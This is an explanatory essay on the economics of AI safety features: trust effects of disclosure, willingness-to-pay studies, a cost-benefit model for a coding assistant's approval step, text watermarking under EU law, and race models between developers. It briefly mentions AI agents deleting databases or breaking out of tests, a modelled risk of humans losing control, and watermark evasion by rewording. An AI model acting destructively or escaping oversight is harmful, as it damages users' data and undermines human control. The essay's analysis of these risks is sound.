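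However, both groups read the same letter, so the quality of the writing can't explain the difference in trust. Trust also dropped when people were told that a person had checked the work, which ought to have reassured anyone worried mainly about errors. If two designers use the same AI tool and only one admits it, clients will trust that designer less, even though admitting it is a reason to trust them more. On this view, people lose trust because using AI breaks with custom, and this discourages others from being honest about it.

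The second argument fits the dismissal letter better, because the reported reasons concern custom, commitment and sincerity. But this doesn't rule out the first, since these experiments didn't compare people's trust with the quality of the discloser's work. The grading study has a similar gap. An earlier study that Kizilcec cites found that 66% of typical peer grades were within 10% of the instructor's, so about a third were further off. Some of the learners who lost trust after seeing the individual grades may have been right to lose it.

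The meal experiment is the clearest example of lower trust looking like an improvement. People who enjoy demanding thought had less trust, followed fewer wrong suggestions, and scored no worse overall (68% compared with 66%).

A researcher can separate the two readings only by varying the quality of the work independently of the disclosure. In this invented example, an assistant is right 80% of the time, and a warning label reduces overall acceptance from 76% to 68%. The last two rows show two ways this could happen.

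| Version | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 60% | 76% | 72% |
| Label that makes users more selective | 78% | 28% | 68% | 77% |
| Label that makes users warier of everything | 72% | 52% | 68% | 67% |

Both labels reduce acceptance by the same amount, and a questionnaire might show the same drop in trust for each. But users make better decisions with the selective label than they did before, and worse ones with the other label. The company should keep the selective label and count any lost goodwill as part of the alignment tax. It should redesign or drop the other label.

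A general notice such as "AI wrote this" can't show people which answers are wrong, so this test may be too demanding for it. The researcher can instead ask people how many of the next 100 answers they expect to be right. If the true figure is 80 and the notice lowers the average guess from 95 to 82, trust has become better calibrated. If the guess falls to 60, people have overreacted. The researcher could also put the same notice on a better and a worse system and check whether people end up trusting the better one more.

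Time may also help separate the two explanations. If the trust penalty comes from breaking with custom, it should shrink as the custom changes, even if the AI gets no better, whereas a penalty based on real errors should last until the errors become rarer. In an article on the University of Arizona's website, the researchers say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more widespread and perhaps more reliable. Because customs and error rates may change together, a falling penalty alone wouldn't show which explanation is right, so researchers would have to record error rates alongside trust.

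The coding-assistant company can collect most of these data in one trial. It could assign 400 subscribers each to the baseline, the approval step and the log, and plant a few faults in the assistant's work. It could then record how much subscribers trust the assistant, how often they accept its good and bad work, and how accurate they think it is. It should repeat the measurements after a month, when the features are no longer new and subscribers may have stopped reading them.

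## Checking whether trust shows in what people use and pay for

Subscribers can give the coding assistant a higher trust rating without spending more on it. The company earns more only if the added trust makes people subscribe, stay longer or pay more. People often say they value safety or privacy but choose products for other reasons.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Of the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for only 7%. The share of users with a paid plan was almost the same, at 34% for Claude and 32% for ChatGPT. More than 80% of users were concerned about what companies do with their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

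Using a product can also increase people's trust in it. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it in their top three for trust, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. A single survey can't show whether using Claude raised their trust or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to try it.

Better evidence comes from choice experiments with prices, field experiments, and changes in use after a public event.

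### Putting a price on a feature

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and features. A statistical model then estimates a coefficient for each feature, which measures how much the feature adds to a product's appeal, and another for price, which is normally negative. Willingness to pay is the extra price at which a buyer is indifferent between having a feature and not having it:

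willingness to pay = feature's coefficient ÷ size of the price coefficient

Suppose the readable log raises a plan's appeal by 0.6, and each extra dollar a month lowers it by 0.2 (both figures are invented). Willingness to pay for the log is then 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = $3 a month.

In the logit model that researchers commonly use, only half of subscribers would choose the plan with the log if it cost $3 more than the plan without it. The share would be 65% if both plans cost the same, 55% if the log cost $2 more and 40% if it cost $5 more.

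Zou used this method to value three ways of handling users' data. Six times, each person chose one of two imaginary plans or took neither. People would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of AI training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review.

The three average values add up to $20.63 a month, slightly more than the $20 price of a standard Claude subscription. That total is hard to reconcile with the 18% who had ever paid for better privacy. Some people may never have seen a suitable plan, and about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. But the choices were hypothetical, and Zou left out cases where people chose neither plan, so the values only reflect people willing to choose one of the plans. They also concern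 privacy and advertising, so they don't show what people would pay for an approval step or a safety certificate.

### What buyers would pay for a security label

Labels on internet-connected devices (the "Internet of Things", or IoT) are a closer match for a safety certificate. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 3,000 adults in the United Kingdom, of whom 2,918 remained after attention checks. Each person made 20 choices, each time picking one of three devices or none. They saw two of four types of device (security cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearables). Some devices carried a security label, and the researchers tested seven versions of it.

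Better functions were worth an extra £48 on a £100 camera and £148 on a £351 television. Two of the labels that listed details, such as how long the maker would supply updates, were worth about as much as better functions, except on televisions. Otherwise, a label was typically worth 27 to 63% as much as better functions. The average was 40%, which would be about £19 for the camera.

Some of this money was for having a label at all. Even a label that disclosed a short update period and data sharing with other companies roughly doubled the odds that people would choose a device, compared with no label. Only the worst grade, a red G, reduced what people would pay, by £3 to £12. A label can therefore raise sales even when it doesn't show that a device is secure.

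People also tend to overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake, which economists call hypothetical bias. Johnson and colleagues tried to reduce it by warning participants about it. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that used an incentive. The researchers promised 180 American participants a discount coupon for a $60 device, based on one of each person's choices picked at random. Anyone who exaggerated what they would pay risked a smaller coupon. The device didn't exist, and the researchers later explained the deception and paid everyone $10.

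In the first part, 130 people valued single improvements. In the second, 50 people compared smart speakers with three labels.

| Comparison | Extra amount people would pay |
|---|---|
| Most protective label instead of least protective | $38.36 |
| Most protective label instead of "not disclosed" | $33.63 |
| Least protective label instead of "not disclosed" | −$22.83 |

These sums are large for a $60 speaker, but they are not very precise. Going by the second and third rows, people would pay about $56 more for the most protective label than for the least protective, but the difference was $38 when the two were compared directly. The price lists stopped at a difference of $45, which may explain part of the gap. The 50 people were also all interested in a smart speaker and had correctly answered questions about the label's terms, whereas many shoppers would hardly read the label.

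The last row of the table shows a problem for transparency features. A maker with weak security could charge more by saying nothing about it than by disclosing it, because some buyers assume that an unlabelled device is about as safe as others. Emami-Naeini and colleagues therefore recommend making labels compulsory.

Their results on single improvements are more relevant to the approval step. People considered multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity) safer than a password alone, but they wouldn't pay more for it, mainly because it was less convenient. Subscribers might agree that an approval step makes the assistant safer and still not pay for it. Several improvements together were worth less to people than the sum of their separate values, so adding the company's estimates for the approval step and the log could overstate what the two are worth together.

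Sales records cover real purchases rather than hypothetical ones. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, studied device sales and found signs that affordable devices with good security and privacy sold better when buyers could see relevant information at the point of purchase. They couldn't determine why these devices sold better. A maker that takes security seriously may also make better devices or advertise more.

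### When small rewards outweigh stated preferences

*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) reports a field experiment, which randomly changes what people encounter in a real setting and records what they do. It took place during the launch of a digital wallet for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students who said they cared about privacy gave up private data quite easily for a small reward. The reward was free pizza (World Economic Forum, *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?*, 2017), and it sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

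Small differences in effort also mattered. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which one students chose, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy made students less likely to avoid surveillance, so an irrelevant badge can raise use as well as trust.

The experiment is good evidence that stated concern is a poor guide to behaviour when the alternative is slightly cheaper or easier, but it doesn't prove that people place no value on privacy. A student may have judged, perhaps correctly, that sharing a friend's details would do little harm, and the loss fell partly on the friend. The stakes were also much lower than for someone whose coding assistant could delete a database.

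Researchers disagree about whether better information would close the gap. Zou found that people who knew whether their assistant trained on conversations used an average of 0.34 more privacy tools, after adjusting for their concern and other traits, and concludes that the main problem is ignorance. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, report that giving students more information about the trade-offs didn't make them act more consistently with their stated preferences. The experiment is stronger evidence about cause and effect, because the people in Zou's study who knew the policy may have looked it up because they already wanted to protect their data. So explaining the log better may not make the coding-assistant company's subscribers willing to pay for it.

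### Why support for AI rules doesn't predict purchases

In polls, large majorities regularly favor AI safety, even if it slows development. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of American adults in a 2025 Gallup poll wanted the government to maintain "rules for AI safety and data security", "even if it means developing AI ...". Only 9% preferred development "as quickly as possible, even if it means reducing rules", and 11% were unsure. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted.

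Later polls point in the same direction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that in April 2026 most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

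A poll's wording can change the size of the majority it finds. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons, which few people would oppose. In another question, support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from a data centre with no AI rules to one with safeguards.

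Even a perfectly worded poll about public rules would predict sales poorly. A rule applies to everyone, so a voter can expect it to reduce a risk to the whole country. One person who buys a safer assistant hardly changes that risk but pays the full price, so someone can vote for strict rules and buy the cheapest assistant without contradiction. The drawbacks also differ, since slower AI development is a vague, shared loss, while an extra $3 appears on the subscriber's own bill.

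Heavy users of AI and non-users have similar views on its regulation and its risk to privacy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 adults, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Similarly, 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected AI to harm privacy and data security. In a Pew survey described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49% of adults used chatbots, although 59% did not trust companies to handle AI responsibly.

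Polls are more useful for predicting which features the law will make part of every company's baseline.

### Claude and ChatGPT after the Pentagon dispute

In late February 2026, Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after refusing to loosen its safeguards on the military use of Claude. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and some people on social media called for a boycott of ChatGPT.

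*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. The table shows changes in the United States from one day to the next.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Uninstalls, 28 February | +295% | Not given |

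The rise in uninstalls doesn't show how many people left. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day (an invented figure), a 295% rise means that about four in 1,000 did so. The fall in daily users is partly explained by the day of the week, because 28 February was a Saturday and people use work tools less at weekends. ChatGPT had 2% fewer daily app users and 17% fewer website visits that day than on Monday 23 February. Worldwide, the number of daily ChatGPT users rose by 3% on Monday 2 March.

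Claude's daily users in the United States grew by about 27% over the three days from 27 February, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's. If that ratio also held in the United States, Claude's gain equalled less than half a per cent of ChatGPT's users. New Claude users may also have kept using ChatGPT, since *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that people commonly keep two or three assistants.

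Several other things could have contributed to Claude's rise:

- Claude had already climbed from 124th place in Apple's American app rankings on 28 January to just over 20 places from the top by 22 February.
- Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements promising that Claude, unlike ChatGPT, would never show adverts. Some people may have switched to avoid adverts, which Zou's participants valued at $6.46 a month.
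- Anthropic had released popular new products and a feature for importing memories from another assistant, which made switching easier.
- The dispute put Claude's name in the news, so some people may have downloaded it out of curiosity.

Comparing Claude with a product outside the dispute can help to separate these causes. On 27 and 28 February, Claude's American downloads grew by an average of 44% a day, while those of Google's Gemini grew by 9%. Subtracting Gemini's growth leaves 35 percentage points for causes specific to Claude. But that figure still includes the effects of Anthropic's advertising and new products, and Gemini may have gained people who were leaving ChatGPT.

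Payments are better evidence than free downloads. Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, according to an analysis of card transactions from about 28 million American consumers, reported in eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. The steepest rise in new subscribers lasted from late January through February, so much of it came before the contract ended, though news of the dispute had begun to appear. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) described a steady rise since January, with paying consumers up 75%. The two growth figures probably use different measures or starting dates, but neither is evidence that the last weekend of February explains most of the growth.

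The dispute probably led some people to change apps, since the timing of the uninstalls and one-star reviews is hard to explain otherwise. But they were reacting to a company's conduct and a political argument, so their response is weak evidence of what a subscriber would pay for a safety feature in the product.

### The protest over ChatGPT's change of model

In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that OpenAI was moving some sensitive or emotional conversations from the model they had selected to another one. OpenAI intended the change as a safety measure. Many users protested online, and some subscribers complained that they weren't getting the model they were paying for.

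The protest is good evidence that a safety feature can make some users angry, but we can't tell from complaints how many people cancelled or used ChatGPT less. The users who posted were probably more attached to a particular model than most. People who welcomed the change or never noticed it had little reason to post.

It is also unclear why users were angry. They may have objected to the safety measure itself, the other model's style, the lack of notice or being unable to opt out of the switch between models. Many of GPT-4o's devoted users were already upset because OpenAI had briefly withdrawn that older model when it launched GPT-5 a month earlier.

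Another release shows how easily such causes get mixed up. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) studied Reddit discussions around new AI models and found that opinion worsened after the release of Claude 4.1. One of the main themes was a new weekly usage limit, which Anthropic had announced about two weeks before the release. Someone who looked only at the release date could have blamed the model for anger about the limit.

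OpenAI could have separated the effects of its change by leaving a random group of users on the old system and giving another group the switch with a clear notice and an explanation. Comparing cancellations between the groups would have shown how many the safety measure caused and how many of those were due to the way OpenAI introduced it.

### A price test for the coding assistant

Suppose subscribers in the invented company's choice experiment value the readable log at $3 a month on average. For 100,000 subscribers, that comes to $3.6 million a year, which is a rough estimate of the log's value to them, not of the revenue it would bring in. To estimate revenue, the company could offer the log as an optional extra at randomly assigned prices. The results in the table are invented.

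| Monthly price | Subscribers who buy | Annual revenue from 100,000 subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | $120,000 |
| $3 | 4% | $144,000 |
| $5 | 2% | $120,000 |

The best price brings in 4% of the $3.6 million. Some subscribers might value the log but ignore the offer, so the test could understate demand. Offering the approval step this way would also be a poor choice, because subscribers who declined it would have less protection.

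The company could instead give a feature to a random group for free and see whether more of them stay than in a group without it. If about 90% of subscribers normally stay for three months, the company would need about 14,400 people in each group to detect a difference of 1 percentage point, by the rule of thumb used earlier for trust ratings. A few hundred people would be enough to measure trust but far too few to measure this effect on revenue.

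Suppose the company puts 15,000 subscribers in each group, and 91% of those with the log stay, compared with 90% of those without it. The margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the true gain is probably between 0.3 and 1.7 points. Across all 100,000 subscribers, a lasting gain of 1 point is worth $240,000 a year, and the range is about $80,000 to $400,000. This estimate leaves out any new customers the log would attract, and the gain could shrink once a rival offered the same feature.

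## Weighing the cost against trust and harm avoided

The coding-assistant company can now put its estimates for the approval step into one comparison. It should adopt the feature if the left side is larger than the right:

value of added trust + expected harm avoided > development + lost capability + running cost + users' time + delay

Expected harm avoided is the fall in the chance of an accident multiplied by the accident's cost. A feature that lowers the yearly chance of a $5 million accident from 20% to 10% avoids $500,000 of expected harm a year.

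The estimates of cost, added trust and harm avoided must cover the same period, use the same baseline, and count each effect only once. If a feature prevents an accident that would have driven away 500 subscribers, the company can count their fees as added trust or as harm avoided, but counting them as both would overstate the feature's benefit. Added trust and harm avoided can also be negative, because users may dislike a feature, and a feature that makes them trust bad work increases harm.

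### Who pays for the approval step

The table completes the invented example for the first year. It assumes that a separate checker picks out the risky commands, so the assistant's own model keeps its skills.

| Term | First-year amount (invented) | Who mostly pays or benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Added trust | $240 for each subscriber kept | The company |
| Harm avoided | Depends on the accident | The company, its subscribers and outsiders whose data could leak |
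| Development | $180,000 | The company |
| Lost capability | About zero | Subscribers, and the company if they leave |
| Running cost | $300,000 of computing | The company |
| Users' time | 200,000 hours | Subscribers |
| Delay | $138,000 | The company, and customers who have to wait |

Development, computing and delay cost the company $618,000. Each subscriber pays $240 a year and accounts for an average of $60 of the company's $6 million annual computing bill, which leaves $180. To recover the $618,000 in a year, the company has to keep about 3,430 subscribers who would otherwise have left. Counting revenue alone, it would have to keep about 2,575, or 2.6% of the total. Both figures assume these subscribers would have left at the start of the year, since keeping someone who would have left in June brings in only half as much.

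The feature's average yearly cost falls over a longer period, because the company pays for most of the development and all of the delay only once. Over three years, development costs $225,000, including upkeep and minus savings on repairs. Computing costs $900,000 and the delay costs $138,000. The total averages $421,000 a year, or about what 1,750 subscribers pay in annual fees.

If the approval step doesn't increase trust at all, it has to repay its cost through the harm it prevents. It would have to make a $5 million accident about 12 percentage points less likely in the first year, which is impossible if the chance was only 5% to begin with. A reduction that large is also hard to get from people who click through prompts. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If each accident starts with one such command and subscribers do no better, the starting chance would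 have to be about 91% for the step to lower it by 12 points. An automatic check that stopped 89%, as Anthropic's classifier did with the same commands, could achieve that reduction from a starting chance of about 14%.

Most decisions will involve both benefits. If the step keeps 1,000 subscribers, it earns $240,000, and the probability of the accident has to fall by only 7.6 percentage points to cover the rest of the cost.

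### When the company's accounts and the full accounts disagree

These figures leave out the subscribers' 200,000 hours, which are worth $6 million at the $30 an hour used earlier, or $10 million at $50 an hour, which may be closer to a programmer's pay. Including them brings the full cost to $6.6 million or $10.6 million, most of which never appears in the company's books. A company that kept 3,500 more subscribers would call the approval step a success even if the step wasted far more of its customers' time than it saved.

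A company can also reject a feature whose total benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose an accident would cost the company $1 million and outsiders $30 million, and the approval step lowers its probability by 30 percentage points. The company avoids only $300,000 of expected harm to itself, less than half of what it spends, so it rejects the feature. Including harm to outsiders, the step avoids $9.3 million of expected harm, which is more than its full cost at $30 an hour but less than its full cost at $50.

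When a subscriber stays with a safer product instead of moving to a rival, the revenue the company keeps is largely revenue the rival loses. Society gains only if the subscriber is better off staying.

It may be easier to settle the question by improving the design than by refining the estimate. If a sandbox removed 84% of the prompts, subscribers would spend 32,000 hours a year on approvals. At $30 an hour, that time would be worth $960,000, and the full cost would fall to about $1.6 million plus the cost of the sandbox.

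The readable log is much cheaper. It costs $45,000 to build and delays nothing, so it pays for itself if it keeps 188 subscribers for a year. Even the low estimate from the invented retention trial, $80,000 a year, would cover the cost. But in the invented trust test, the log led subscribers to accept more faulty work. Unless faults are rare, the log could raise revenue while making customers worse off, so the company should measure its fault rate before treating the extra trust as a benefit.

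### Text watermarking as a real decision

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that a detector can look for. This transparency feature mainly serves people other than the user, such as teachers.

A simple watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model favours one half when several words would do equally well. Ordinary text takes about 50% of its words from the favoured halves. If marked text takes 60%, a 200-word passage contains about 120 of them, a number that ordinary text reaches only about 0.3% of the time. Short passages are hard to identify reliably because the equivalent number for 50 words is 30, which ordinary text reaches about 10% of the time.

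Google tested whether its watermark, SynthID, made its Gemini chatbot's answers worse. The live experiment covered about 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not, and Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* in 2024. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Such ratings are a crude measure of quality, but with so many responses, a large loss would probably have shown. Google put the system into use in Gemini.

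OpenAI also had a watermarking method but didn't release it. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces a Wall Street Journal report from August 2024, in which people familiar with the project said the method had been ready for about a year. One said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI had therefore already spent most of the development cost, which no longer mattered to the decision about release.

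The obstacle was users' trust. Willison (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of two surveys that OpenAI commissioned or ran in April 2023. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but 69% of ChatGPT users thought that detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

Google's experiment and OpenAI's survey are compatible because Google measured whether people noticed a difference in the answers, while OpenAI asked how they would react to knowing about the watermark. The survey is weak evidence of lost revenue, since people often don't do what they say they will, and "less" could mean one fewer conversation a month. If the 30% had each cut their use by a tenth, total use would have fallen by about 3%. Still, a company could reasonably hesitate to add a feature that offers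 its own customers little and might drive some of them away.

Willison adds that a student determined to cheat can use a model without a watermark. The watermark then prevents little harm and still puts the company at a disadvantage.

### How European law changed the decision

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens but not shorter text. They must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge,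 and make it work with other companies' systems by 2 February 2027.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. The same article lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

EU law now requires a minimum level of watermarking for users there. A customer who dislikes the watermark has less reason to leave, because the law also covers competitors. Elsewhere, each company still has a choice, and the two leading companies again chose differently from each other.

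Anthropic began marking Claude's text worldwide in August. OpenAI was then working mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). In October OpenAI announced a text watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU only. Developers anywhere can turn it on for text they get through OpenAI's programming interface, where it is off by default (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). OpenAI said it started in one region to learn from real use. The 2023 survey also suggests a commercial reason, though nothing published shows that it influenced the decision.

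The watermark's benefit is modest so far. With its detector set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked text, OpenAI caught about 80% of 200-token watermarked passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was much poorer for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut the detection rate to 17%.

These figures help in judging users' fear of false accusations. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by ChatGPT. If the detector catches 80% of the AI essays, the school flags 80 of them and about 9 honest ones, so about 10% of the accused students are innocent. If the students who used ChatGPT change a quarter of the words, the school flags only 17 AI essays but still 9 honest ones, and the innocent share rises to about 35%. Partly because of such errors, OpenAI is limiting the detector to approved researchers and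 expert organisations at first.

Some users object on principle to any loss of quality. Daring Fireball's blog post *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) calls it unacceptable for a tool to give up any clarity or quality to hide clues about where a text came from. Google's ratings can't answer this objection, because an average over millions of chats is weak evidence about one writer's carefully chosen sentence. A company can respect the objection only where the law allows it to offer an unmarked version.

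### When a rival can skip the cost

The condition in OpenAI's survey, that a rival didn't add watermarks, applies to most costly safety features. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of the problem, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out. Several companies race to develop a transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow it down:

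score = c − s

The company with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every company with nothing.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, and losing the race is as bad for them as a disaster. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, it can adopt a safety level of 0.3, because a rival that took no precautions could only tie. If the leader were any more cautious, the rival could win by dropping its precautions. A safety level of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the companies are equally capable, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

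Disaster is less likely if losing is less painful. When losing is only half as bad as a disaster, the rival has more to lose by gambling, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when companies know more about one another's capabilities.

In this model, companies choose once, and safety always slows them down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that keep advancing and decide when to stop. Each prefers to continue while the percentage gain in profit from doing so exceeds the risk of disaster. If another month would raise future profits by 5% and carry a 3% risk, a company continues. Once the risk reaches 5%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

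If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by that point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. A moderate improvement in monitoring can even make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. In this model, it helps to have fast and reliable information about what a rival is doing, as distinct from how capable it is.

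*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing is the best choice whatever the others do. It argues that racing also raises the risk to the racer, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that when one party speeds up, the others become more likely to do the same. If this is right, a company has a reason to slow down even without a binding agreement.

The models show why competition could reduce safety, but they provide no evidence of how much it does. Companies do face financial pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and investors will expect a profit. But the race model fits some decisions much better than others. For example, when a coding assistant deletes a database, the victim is usually the maker's own customer,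 so the maker has a commercial reason to prevent it whether or not its rivals do.

### What the leading companies have promised

OpenAI has written its rivals' conduct into its policy on severe risks. Under the version described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to meet four conditions:

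- It confirms that the risks have really changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Such a clause can make sense under the decision rule. If criminals can already get dangerous help from an unguarded model, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm but have the same drawbacks as before. This argument applies to misuse, where the attacker can choose between products, but not to accidents, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents any less likely to break out of a test. The last condition is a weak limit because it lets the least careful developer's safeguards become the minimum. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

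Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web recalled in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). In a race, a unilateral pause sets a company back more than any other kind of safety measure, because its competitors carry on. A promise to pause is also most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, so it is still willing to slow down, but it can end a voluntary delay whenever it wants.

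That article reported on an 18 November statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (November 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

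In his essay of 30 November, Amodei defended the strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that adopts good practices can make others follow, because employees, customers and journalists reward those practices. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

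Amodei's argument adds benefits to the decision rule that subscriber numbers don't measure. A safety feature may help its maker attract scarce staff, and it may prevent harm from other companies' products if they copy it. This is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection, and rivals can show interest in a practice without adopting it. The spread of text watermarks from Anthropic to OpenAI doesn't support his argument either, because the law required both companies to act.

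He and his critics disagree mainly about what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. A dated list of safety practices that rivals copied with no law requiring it, together with an estimate of how much Anthropic's models sped up the development of everyone else's, would be much better evidence than the signatures or the anecdotes.

### Where the computing for safety should come from

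An AI developer that decides to do more safety research also has to decide what to give up for it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two sources: the computing that serves customers and the computing that makes models more capable. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a single company under a regulator, with these assumptions:

- At full speed, 50% of computing goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.
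- The company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The chance that humans permanently lose control on the way is 75%.
- Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing, and the rest grows with the square root of the computing spent on it.
- Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months, about 2.1 months' worth, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.
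- The danger ends when the 18 months of development, plus any delay, are over.

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating it. Gan also based the strength of safety research on a judgement in that example, interpreting it to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%.

If all the extra safety computing comes from customers at a constant rate, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57.7%. Customers' share drops from 45% to 35.2%. They lose over a fifth of their computing but only 11.5% of its value, because Gan assumes that the last unit is worth half as much as the average one. For a similar reason, nearly tripling the safety computing speeds up learning by only about 36%.

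If the company puts more than a third of its computing into safety at first and reduces the share to 5% by the midpoint, the risk falls by about another 7 points, to 51.0%, with the same loss to customers. This works because safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the later danger, and customers lose less when models are still weak and computing is scarce.

Taking the computing from capability research instead also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each dangerous stage. Each unit therefore cuts the risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But slower progress also delays the end of capability research, when its computing could serve customers. The better source depends on how much of that computing customers could then use, and Gan puts the dividing line at a customer share of 63.5%. If customers would get 95%, the computing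 for safety research should come from their share now. If they would stay at 45%, some should come from capability research as well, and with constant shares the risk then falls to 54.8% instead of 57.7%.

That answer is easy to reverse. If capability research takes more than 64% of computing at the start, slowing it is the cheaper way to free up computing in every case. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that computing served free users or the company's own staff, so the research share could be below 64%. The answer also depends on how quickly extra computing is assumed to lose its value to customers.

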